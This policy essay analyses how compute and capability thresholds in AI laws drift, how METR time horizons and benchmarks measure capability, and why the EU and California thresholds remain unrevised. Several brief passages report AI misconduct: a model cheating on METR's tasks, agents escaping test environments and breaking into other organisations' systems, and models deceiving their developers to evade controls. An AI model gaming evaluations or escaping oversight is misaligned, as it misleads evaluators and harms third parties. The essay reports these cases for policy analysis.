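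Lowering a compute line too slowly is still better than leaving it fixed, but lowering it too fast can be worse. Suppose a legislature in early 2024 had lowered its line by 3× a year, the rate in the best study available, while the true rate was 10×. After three years the line would be 37 times too high, compared with 1,000 times if it had never been adjusted. If the legislature had instead chosen 60× and the true rate was 3×, the line would be 8,000 times too low after three years and would cover projects that run on one chip. Without any adjustment, it would have been 27 times too high.

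The pace may also change within the window. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models' scores rose by 0.35 points a year on their scale until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. The scores reflect compute and methods together, but someone who fitted the trend in early 2024 would have found about half the pace that followed. The acceleration may not be real, since their procedure detected one in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none. A legislature would face the same uncertainty when deciding whether to change its formula.

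### What training compute leaves out

Even an exact value of g for pretraining would leave out several ways a model gains capability. Most of them leave a fixed line too high.

The first is computation at the time of use. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. However, that gain requires extra computation for every answer. Scher thinks the added cost matters little for catastrophic risk, and cites work in which a language model developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. That is convincing for harms that need only a few successes, but a harm that needs millions of long answers would still take a lot of hardware.

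Reinforcement learning after pretraining also leaves the line too high, and counting its compute may not help much. Epoch's review includes estimates that single techniques applied after pretraining improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute would. Scher believes that for most models in his data, reinforcement learning used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining, though he names Grok 4 as an exception. For example, a model might use 5 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and another 10% for reinforcement learning that improves it as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. The total for both stages would be 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the model would perform like one trained with 5 × 10^26. The counted total will rise as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, but they publish too little for anyone to estimate a trend.

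*Distillation* means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the compute, so a line set at the teacher's compute is about thirty times too high for the copy. Under a scope threshold, the teacher must be tested and its copies are exempt. But someone must first train the teacher, and distillation alone doesn't make the copy more capable than the teacher. A worldwide limit that stopped anyone from training the teacher would therefore remove this source of drift for capabilities that no existing model has.

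Reuse of existing models can make a training compute threshold either too high or too low. *Beyond Training* cites four ways a developer could stay under a training threshold and still have a frontier model, and three of them start from an existing model. If the law counts only the new computation, the threshold is too high for the modified model. If it also counts the original model's compute, the threshold is too low, because it catches anyone who makes a trivial change to a very large model.

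### Is compute still good enough for a first filter?

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all this and reply that a first filter can be inaccurate as long as it picks out the models that deserve a closer look. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives them some support, concluding that more compute was the main cause of advances at the frontier. Over the period it covers, frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold.

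The same analysis finds that developers differ by up to 61× in the compute they need for a given capability. A capability that takes one company 10^26 FLOP may take another 1.6 × 10^24, so a filter meant to catch both must be set at the lower figure.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Scher estimates used about a tenth as much. The newer model beats the older one when it reasons before answering. Even before reasoning training, the two performed very similarly, so most of the saving in training compute didn't depend on longer answers. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered Qwen2.5-72B but not the stronger model that followed it.

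Compute can therefore distinguish a leading company's largest training run from a university project in the same year, but it can't reliably rank models whose compute differs by less than about a hundredfold, or compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one. If Anthropic is right that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, leading models are now close enough to the American line that these differences determine which side they fall on.

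The 10^25 line may still pick out today's leading models. But if the aim is to find any model that can do what a 10^26 run could have done in 2023, both lines are too high on Epoch's central guess, which is that 10^23 FLOP would now be enough. Hundreds of models had probably passed that level by May 2025.

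## Would thresholds on measured capability hold up better?

A law can also base its threshold on what a model can do, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. Better training methods don't make such a *capability threshold* less effective. If a developer learns to build the same model with a thousandth of the computation, the new model still crosses the threshold because it has the same abilities.

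The usual form of the rule comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must hold the model back until it does. In the paper's main example, X is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is whatever keeps consumers from easily getting that help. People who disagree about whether such models are coming soon can still agree to this rule, because a developer whose models never reach X pays for little more than testing.

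Nobody can observe capability directly, so regulators would rely on test scores. A score is also a proxy, though it is closer to the danger than compute is. A rule that sets a capability level needs a test that can detect that level. The measurement window matters more for a rule that limits the pace of progress, such as "no faster than the past trend", because that rule needs a representative period of the past as well as a good test.

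### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known general measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR has people with relevant expertise work through a set of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of any length:

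p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first result for that model. Its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, which implies that b is about 0.58. That slope is very gentle, so a small difference in success rate makes a large difference in horizon. A model that succeeded on 60% of five-hour tasks instead of 50% would have a 50% horizon twice as long.

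The choice of success rate can also change which model counts as the most advanced. Opus 4.5 set a record at a 50% success rate, but at 80% it was about level with older models. A legislature would have to pick one of these rates, and the right one can't be chosen from the measurements alone because it depends on the task. A 50% rate may already be too strict for a cyberattack that an attacker can retry many times, while even 80% is low for work that a single mistake would ruin.

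### One rule, three baselines

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives new estimates of the leading models' time horizons and of how long those horizons took to double. The doubling time depends on the start date of the period used to measure it. Suppose a treaty signed that month had let horizons grow for two years at the past trend. With a doubling time of d days, the treaty would have allowed them to grow by a factor of 2^(730/d). The last column of the table starts from METR's new estimate for Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes.

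| Start of the window | Doubling time | Growth permitted in two years | Horizon permitted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 13× | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 48× | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 302× | 1,610 hours |

Seventy hours is less than two weeks of full-time work, while the last figure is about forty weeks. A government that wanted a strict treaty and one that wanted a loose one could each use the same METR release to defend its number.

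A drafter in early 2025 would have had little reason to worry about this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the pace for 2023–2025, measured without the shortest tasks, was within 11% of the pace for 2019–2025. METR suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a commentary on the January update, points out that only six data points supported this. Later results still show faster progress since 2023. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, drawn from METR's results file up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and about 129 days since 2023.

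Either window could be the unusual one. The same commentary predicts that the fast pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and developers can no longer scale it up so quickly. If so, the 2024 window covered a one-time speedup, and a treaty based on it would permit far more growth than is likely.

METR's latest work raises the opposite worry. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On AECI, Anthropic's capability index, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If, hypothetically, the normal pace were 1.3 times the baseline, the real acceleration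 would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

So roughly the same years may show fast progress on METR's time horizon and slow progress on AECI. A period can be representative only for a particular measure.

The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are in the data. Anthropic's system card for a small model, Haiku 5.5, gave an estimate of about 1.7. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this rose to 1.9 when METR added models that Anthropic had not released. He thinks that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump and otherwise no change of pace. A treaty body without access to companies' internal models would be in that position. The difference can matter for existing commitments too, since Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold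 in its own safety policy.

### Better tasks move the line

A threshold set at a fixed level of capability avoids the problem of the past trend, but it still depends on the tasks used to measure capability. For the January update, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This changed the scores of the same models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A law with a three-hour threshold would have exempted GPT-5 under the old tasks and covered it under the new ones.

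The trend also changed. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days, which would mean about 104-fold growth over two years instead of 302-fold. METR considers the new collection an improvement, but says its tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different quantity.

If the law names a fixed version of the test, that version will become outdated, but if it follows the latest version, the testers can unintentionally change the legal threshold whenever they improve the test, without a vote by lawmakers. Somebody would have to work out the equivalent threshold for each new version, using models tested on both the old and new versions.

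Even then, the results are imprecise. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. A reviewer of the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* adds that the human times come only from people who finished within an eight-hour limit. Excluding slower people probably makes the tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and so makes the models' horizons too low. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, which makes the horizons too high, since models do much worse on the messier tasks.

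In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. At the post-2023 pace, a 20% drop equals about six weeks of progress. That error is small for such a new scientific measure, but it could determine whether a model near a legal limit is lawful.

The larger difficulty is that most of the tasks are now too short to measure the leading models reliably. METR has so few tasks longer than 16 hours that it calls measurements above that length unreliable. If a treaty set its limit at 70 hours, as the slowest trend in the table would suggest, METR could not currently say with confidence whether a model had crossed it.

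METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if those attempts count as failures and higher if they count as successes. This one judgement makes the highest value at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about twenty months of progress at the post-2023 pace. Testing on more tasks would not settle which value a law should use, because the choice depends on the risk being regulated. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can do an engineer's job should discount the cheating, while one who fears that models will slip out of human control might regard skill at cheating as part of the danger.

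### Wrong answers and different harnesses

Other well-known tests have had faults that would have mattered if a law had relied on them. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics questions, and published a corrected set in June 2026. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, by examining 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. A model that wrote only correct code might therefore never have reached a legal threshold of 90%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, so a regulator would not have known whether to adjust scores up or down.

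A score also depends on the *harness*, the software that presents the task to the model and manages its tools and memory. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments for itself. On the same day in September 2026, its organiser, ARC Prize, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

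METR had a milder version of this problem when it moved its tests to new software. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but METR found that GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, really had done better with the old software.

For a pace rule, the harness should stay the same from year to year, or the trend will include improvements in the harness. For a rule against a dangerous ability, the tester should use the best harness that an attacker could plausibly build. A single official score can't serve both purposes. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues more broadly that the abilities of AI systems increasingly come from the surrounding software and the computing power used to run them, as well as from the model. A regulator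 could correctly find a model below the threshold, and a year later a better harness could take it over the threshold without any retraining, so a kind of drift returns. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models.

Even so, METR's measure is better than a compute count for comparing models from different years. METR puts the first GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 320, a 91-fold difference, and their intervals are far apart. A capability threshold set well inside its test's range can separate two such models, even with errors of 50%. Problems arise when the threshold is near the test's ceiling, as thresholds for catastrophic abilities tend to be, because few or no models have reached them yet.

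### The triggers that governments and companies now propose

The United States has started to build a capability threshold. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The process also determines the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that the deadline is 1 August and that the director of the NSA has the leading role.

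Coverage imposes no legal duty. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that developers may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and the order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Lawyers still expect coverage to matter in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary "in form" and stresses how much official machinery it creates.

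Secrecy helps here because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But it also makes faults harder to find. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because the problems are public, whereas outsiders can't audit a classified test. The order directs the agencies to "maintain" the process as well as develop it, so they can replace tests that have become too easy, but outsiders probably won't notice if they fail to do so.

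Dario Amodei would go further and give authorities the power to stop a model. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) offers "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five principles. He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to slow down enough to develop AI safely.

The fifth principle is an if-then rule enforced by a regulator. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that authorities could stop the company from training or releasing a model if its abilities passed a set level and its safeguards had not improved to match. This ties further development to safeguards instead of to a past trend, so it avoids the problem of the three baselines. But it requires measuring both the model's abilities and its safeguards, and no measure of safeguards is as developed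 as METR's horizon. Blocking training is harder still, because a regulator would have to rely on forecasts or on tests of a partly trained model.

The fourth principle does need a baseline. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which the regulator could extend, before a developer uses a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. "Significantly more capable" means more capable than some earlier model on some test. If the earlier model already has the highest possible score on that test, the next model will look no better and the wait will never start.

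Critics of the outline face the same problem. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. That limit also depends on capability and is much harder to measure, because officials would have to recognise such a system before anyone had finished building it.

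### Several tests, or expert judgement

A common reply is that no sensible law would rely on one test, and the arithmetic supports it. Suppose there are five tests, each of which wrongly flags 10% of harmless models and wrongly clears 10% of dangerous ones, with independent errors. If a single flag triggers the rule, the rule catches 41% of harmless models. If all five tests must flag a model, 41% of dangerous models escape. If three flags are enough to trigger it, both error rates fall below 1%.

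How much a majority of five tests improves on a single test depends on how independent their errors are. If each test is wrong 10% of the time and a shared flaw makes them always err together, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. Some flaws affect only one test, such as the wrong answers in FrontierMath, and a majority rule would largely cancel them. Others are common to nearly all tests. METR warns that AECI, which already combines many benchmarks, covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons must also be scorable by a program. Developers train models on this kind of task with reinforcement learning, so the scores can rise together while ability at other work lags behind.

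More independent measures may disagree too much to combine by formula. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The benchmark index had sped up 1.9 times. METR used its judgement instead of averaging the two, which seems right. It treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

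Expert judgement can handle cheating, odd harnesses and tests that are no longer informative better than a fixed formula can, because an expert can notice that a score no longer means what it used to. But expert judgement is much harder for others to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that drawback because publishing the details might have shown other developers how to go faster. The same objection to publishing would apply to almost any expert panel with deep access to a company.

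A law can build judgement into the trigger itself. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued in June that transparency rules were no longer enough, and in October the company circulated a draft bill that uses no test score. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that a federal judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. These thresholds describe harm, so they won't become outdated when a benchmark does. But somebody still has to estimate the harm before it happens, and if a judge demands solid proof that the harm is imminent, that proof may come too late.

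The government has already restricted one model on judgement alone. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. The two sides disagreed about the baseline, because the officials considered what the model could do, while Anthropic considered how much it added to what attackers already had.

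Access to Fable 5 returned after nineteen days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the department never published its criteria and negotiated the settlement in private. Officials could reverse the decision quickly because they were not bound by a numerical threshold. For the same reason, developers cannot tell from the case what would trigger another order.

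## Can the thresholds in existing AI laws be revised, and why have they lasted?

Officials can legally change both main compute thresholds. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law if neither Parliament nor the national governments object. California's legislature can change the 10^26 threshold by passing a bill, and a state agency advises it every year on whether to do so. Yet both numbers, which go back to judgements officials made in 2023, appear unchanged as of December 2026.

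### How the Commission can move the European line

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by *delegated act* when this is necessary for it to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission changes limited parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require this. The Commission itself judges when a change is necessary, so it can wait a long time without clearly breaking the law.

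Under Article 97, the Commission drafts the act, consults experts named by the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the national governments sit. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

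Under the EU treaties, Parliament can object to the act only if more than half of all its members, including those absent, vote to do so, and the Council needs the votes of at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Neither can rewrite the act, but either could revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts, which otherwise runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically.

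A change takes effect about three to six months after the Commission adopts it. If the Commission had adopted one in the first week of December 2026, the new threshold would normally apply from March 2027, or from June if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. Replacing compute with another measure would be slower. The Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators, but removing compute from the Act would probably take a new law.

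The Act also lets the Commission correct misclassifications one model at a time. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it. The provider can argue in the notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to make the case. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. This rebuttal is hard to use early, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. Before training there is no model to test, so the provider can do little more than compare its design with existing ones.

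The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It weighs criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the model's size, its benchmark results and the number of businesses that use it. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months.

These provisions reduce the harm from a badly placed threshold, but someone has to review each case individually. If a threshold is so low that it covers a hundred harmless models, the Commission may have to read a hundred rebuttals. If it is too high, officials must search for each dangerous model below it, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

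### What the Commission's advisers proposed

Erben and colleagues, including Lennart Heim, recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but their views are their own and don't bind the Commission.

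That advice rests on their view that the threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. They regard tracking a fixed level of capability as increasingly difficult. They accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but they also give two reasons to raise it. A dangerous capability may become less dangerous as society adapts and defenders gain it too, and a regulator can assess only a limited number of models.

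Their framework for adjusting the threshold starts from the number of models to cover, which regulators would choose after studying the market and their own staffing. The threshold then has to keep covering about that many models until the next review. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, or slightly more than doubles every six months. If the regulator wanted to cover about fifteen models and the fifteenth-largest today had used 10^26 FLOP, a threshold meant to last six months would be set at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

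Under the framework, regulators would also check the results before changing the threshold. If tests of the models above it keep finding little risk, the threshold is probably too low. If a dangerous capability spreads to models below it, regulators should first use their other powers, because lowering the threshold would also bring in many old models. Erben and colleagues call lowering it a last resort. They also want regulators to publish the range they expect future thresholds to fall in, so that developers can plan.

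They compare three ways of deciding when the number should change.

| Method | How the line moves | Main advantage | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | It follows the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute | Needs no fresh decision | Developers can't plan; leading companies can influence the line through what they disclose; the rule may miss gains in efficiency |
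| Regular reviews | Officials reconsider it once or twice a year after consulting industry and experts | Thorough and predictable | Developers can time projects around the reviews; the reviews may come too slowly |
| Standing assessment | A permanent expert body follows developments and acts when needed | Responds quickly and builds up expertise | Needs many skilled staff; developers may face duties they didn't expect |

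The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year. The chapter that compares the methods leans towards standing assessment, and mentions emergency changes and a minimum time between changes as possible additions. The two recommendations are compatible, because a permanent body could carry out the twice-yearly reviews.

If the Commission had followed the framework by moving the threshold to 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 and then raising it in step with the expected four- to fivefold annual growth, the threshold would be between 8 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. It would have covered no publicly known model, since the largest run known to Epoch AI in September was about 5 × 10^26. The automatic rule would have done better, because a threshold at a tenth of that run, 5 × 10^25, would have covered it. However, Erben and colleagues meant their projections as non-binding guidance, and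 competent reviewers should have noticed in early 2026 that the expected growth had not appeared.

Erben and colleagues also wrote that the whole approach would fail if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with little compute through later training, because capability would rise while compute barely changed. They saw no sign of this at the time, though they noted that DeepSeek had spent about 20% of one model's compute on later training. OpenAI's gains between GPT-4o and o3, and Anthropic's claim that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, suggest that this shift had at least begun. Erben and colleagues may have expected their advice to become outdated, since they wrote that a year earlier their own recommendations would probably have been different.

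Even the number of models to plan for was very uncertain. The forecasts of how many would exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. A regulator that uses its staff's capacity to help decide where to set the threshold needs a narrower forecast.

### The Commission has not committed to a change

By the summer of 2025 the Commission was considering an update to the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its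 broader plans to simplify EU digital rules.

Seven months after that briefing, the Commission still hadn't committed itself. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi wrote that governments and experts had urged an update and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. He saw the question as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while remaining predictable for firms.

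Lawmakers did amend the Act that year, through Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July and mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the duties on general-purpose models continued to apply. Its list of key amendments does not include the compute threshold, which would fit the Commission's earlier wish to handle the threshold separately.

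No delegated act appears to have followed, and the threshold now has greater consequences. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. The threshold therefore now determines who can face enforcement as well as who has duties.

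### How California gave up a faster procedure

California nearly adopted a quicker procedure than Europe's. In July 2025, the bill that became SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That power was removed by September, and the committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among several changes that the bill's backers made to address opponents' concerns.

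The other changes in the list show hard bargaining. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. Business groups such as the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. The committee does not identify who objected specifically to the Attorney General's power.

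Instead, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence each year and advise the legislature on whether and how to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) listed this duty under "Responsiveness" when it announced the law, and said the advice would draw on the views of interested groups, technological developments and international standards. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

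After that, a legislator has to introduce a bill, both houses have to pass it and the governor has to sign it. A law from the ordinary 2027 session would take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent. By then the number would be more than four years old, counting from President Biden's executive order.

The weaker procedure departs from the advice that SB 53 was meant to follow. The expert report that preceded the law favoured thresholds that officials could update as the technology changed. It also recommended that they take account of capability, risk and the number of commercial users, as Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* notes. Lawmakers kept one technical measure, compute, and added revenue.

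The California Legislature accepts in the opening findings of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed. But SB 53 gives no one a power like the Commission's to designate a model below the threshold, so a California official convinced that a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP was dangerous could not bring it under the law.

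New York and Illinois use the same 10^26 figure, and advice from California's Department of Technology cannot change it there. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028, according to *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026) by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. If California alone lowered its threshold to 10^25, a company whose largest model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have duties in California but could still fall outside the other states' definitions.

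The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, defends transparency rules as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to keep the content of the duties flexible, but a transparency law must still specify whom it covers, and all three states use a fixed number to do so.

### Would a lower line have caught the 2026 hacking incidents?

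In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom responded on 18 September by ordering state agencies to make recommendations by 16 November, including on how to make companies report such losses of control to the state.

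The definition of a "critical safety incident" is a more obvious cause of the gap in SB 53's reporting duty than the 10^26 line. A developer must report an incident only if it meets that definition and involves a model above the line. The definition covers four kinds of incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model and loss of control over it, count only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

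CalMatters attributes the gap to this high bar. A break-in that injures nobody and causes modest damage is reportable only if it meets the definition of deception, and changing the compute threshold would not alter that. The threshold could also have exempted some incidents. If one of the models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a real possibility given Anthropic's claim about its 2026 models, its developer had no duty to report even a death.

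Newsom published the experts' recommendations on 18 November. They would let the state order an emergency shutdown, require independent testing, widen the range of reportable incidents and cut the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters also lists a proposal to make developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Neither its list nor the governor's announcement, as carried by Random Lengths News, includes a change to the 10^26 threshold.

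The proposals could still make the compute threshold matter more. According to the announcement, the state's baseline standards should bind "all AI companies", which taken literally would mean no compute threshold. But lawmakers may find it simpler to attach the new duties to existing definitions. The threshold that now determines who must publish documents would then also determine whose models the state can shut down. Companies near the threshold would have much more reason to fight over it, and it would probably become harder to change.

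### What the record shows about lock-in

*Lock-in* means that a threshold stays in place after its basis has failed, because changing it takes a lot of money or effort or because somebody can block the change. Political scientists and economists have proposed several causes, and the two cases support some of them better than others.

The political scientist George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that a policy becomes harder to change as more actors have to agree and as their preferences grow further apart. California partly fits this argument. Its lawmakers considered letting one official update a key definition, but they met opposition and left every change to both houses of the legislature and the governor. The committee's analysis is the clearest evidence in either case that politics made a threshold harder to revise, but it doesn't show that anyone has blocked a revision. The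 department's first advice isn't due until January, so nobody has tested the procedure.

The theory does not fit Europe well. France and Germany would have needed at least 18 other governments to join them to block a delegated act in the Council, and they wanted a change anyway. Postponing the high-risk rules required Parliament and the Council to agree, and they did so within the same period. The obstacle is that only the Commission can start the process. Parliament and the member states can ask it to act, but they can adopt a new number themselves only by amending the law, which would ordinarily also require a Commission proposal.

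Uncertainty about who would gain can also protect an existing rule. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in a 1991 paper that a majority may reject a reform that would have benefited a majority. Suppose ten developers vote on replacing a compute threshold with a capability test. Four know that they would each save $1 million. Of the other six, two would each save $1 million and four would each lose $1 million, but none of the six knows which group they would be in. Each of the six therefore expects to lose about $333,000 and votes against the reform, which fails by six votes to four even though six of the ten developers would have gained from it.

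This argument probably explains little about why a compute threshold is hard to move, because developers know roughly how much compute their models have used. French and German officials evidently thought they could tell which firms a higher threshold would help. The argument applies better to changing the metric, since developers can't be sure how their future models would score on a new test. Neither case contains evidence that this uncertainty stopped a reform, so the explanation remains conjecture.

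Money that firms have already spent on compliance is another plausible reason the thresholds have lasted, but it can't explain why the Commission first hesitated. France and Germany were asking for a higher threshold in July 2025, before the duties for general-purpose models applied. Compliance spending may matter more from now on. A company that has already set up its testing and reporting has less to gain from a higher threshold than one that hasn't, and it may want its rivals to bear the same costs.

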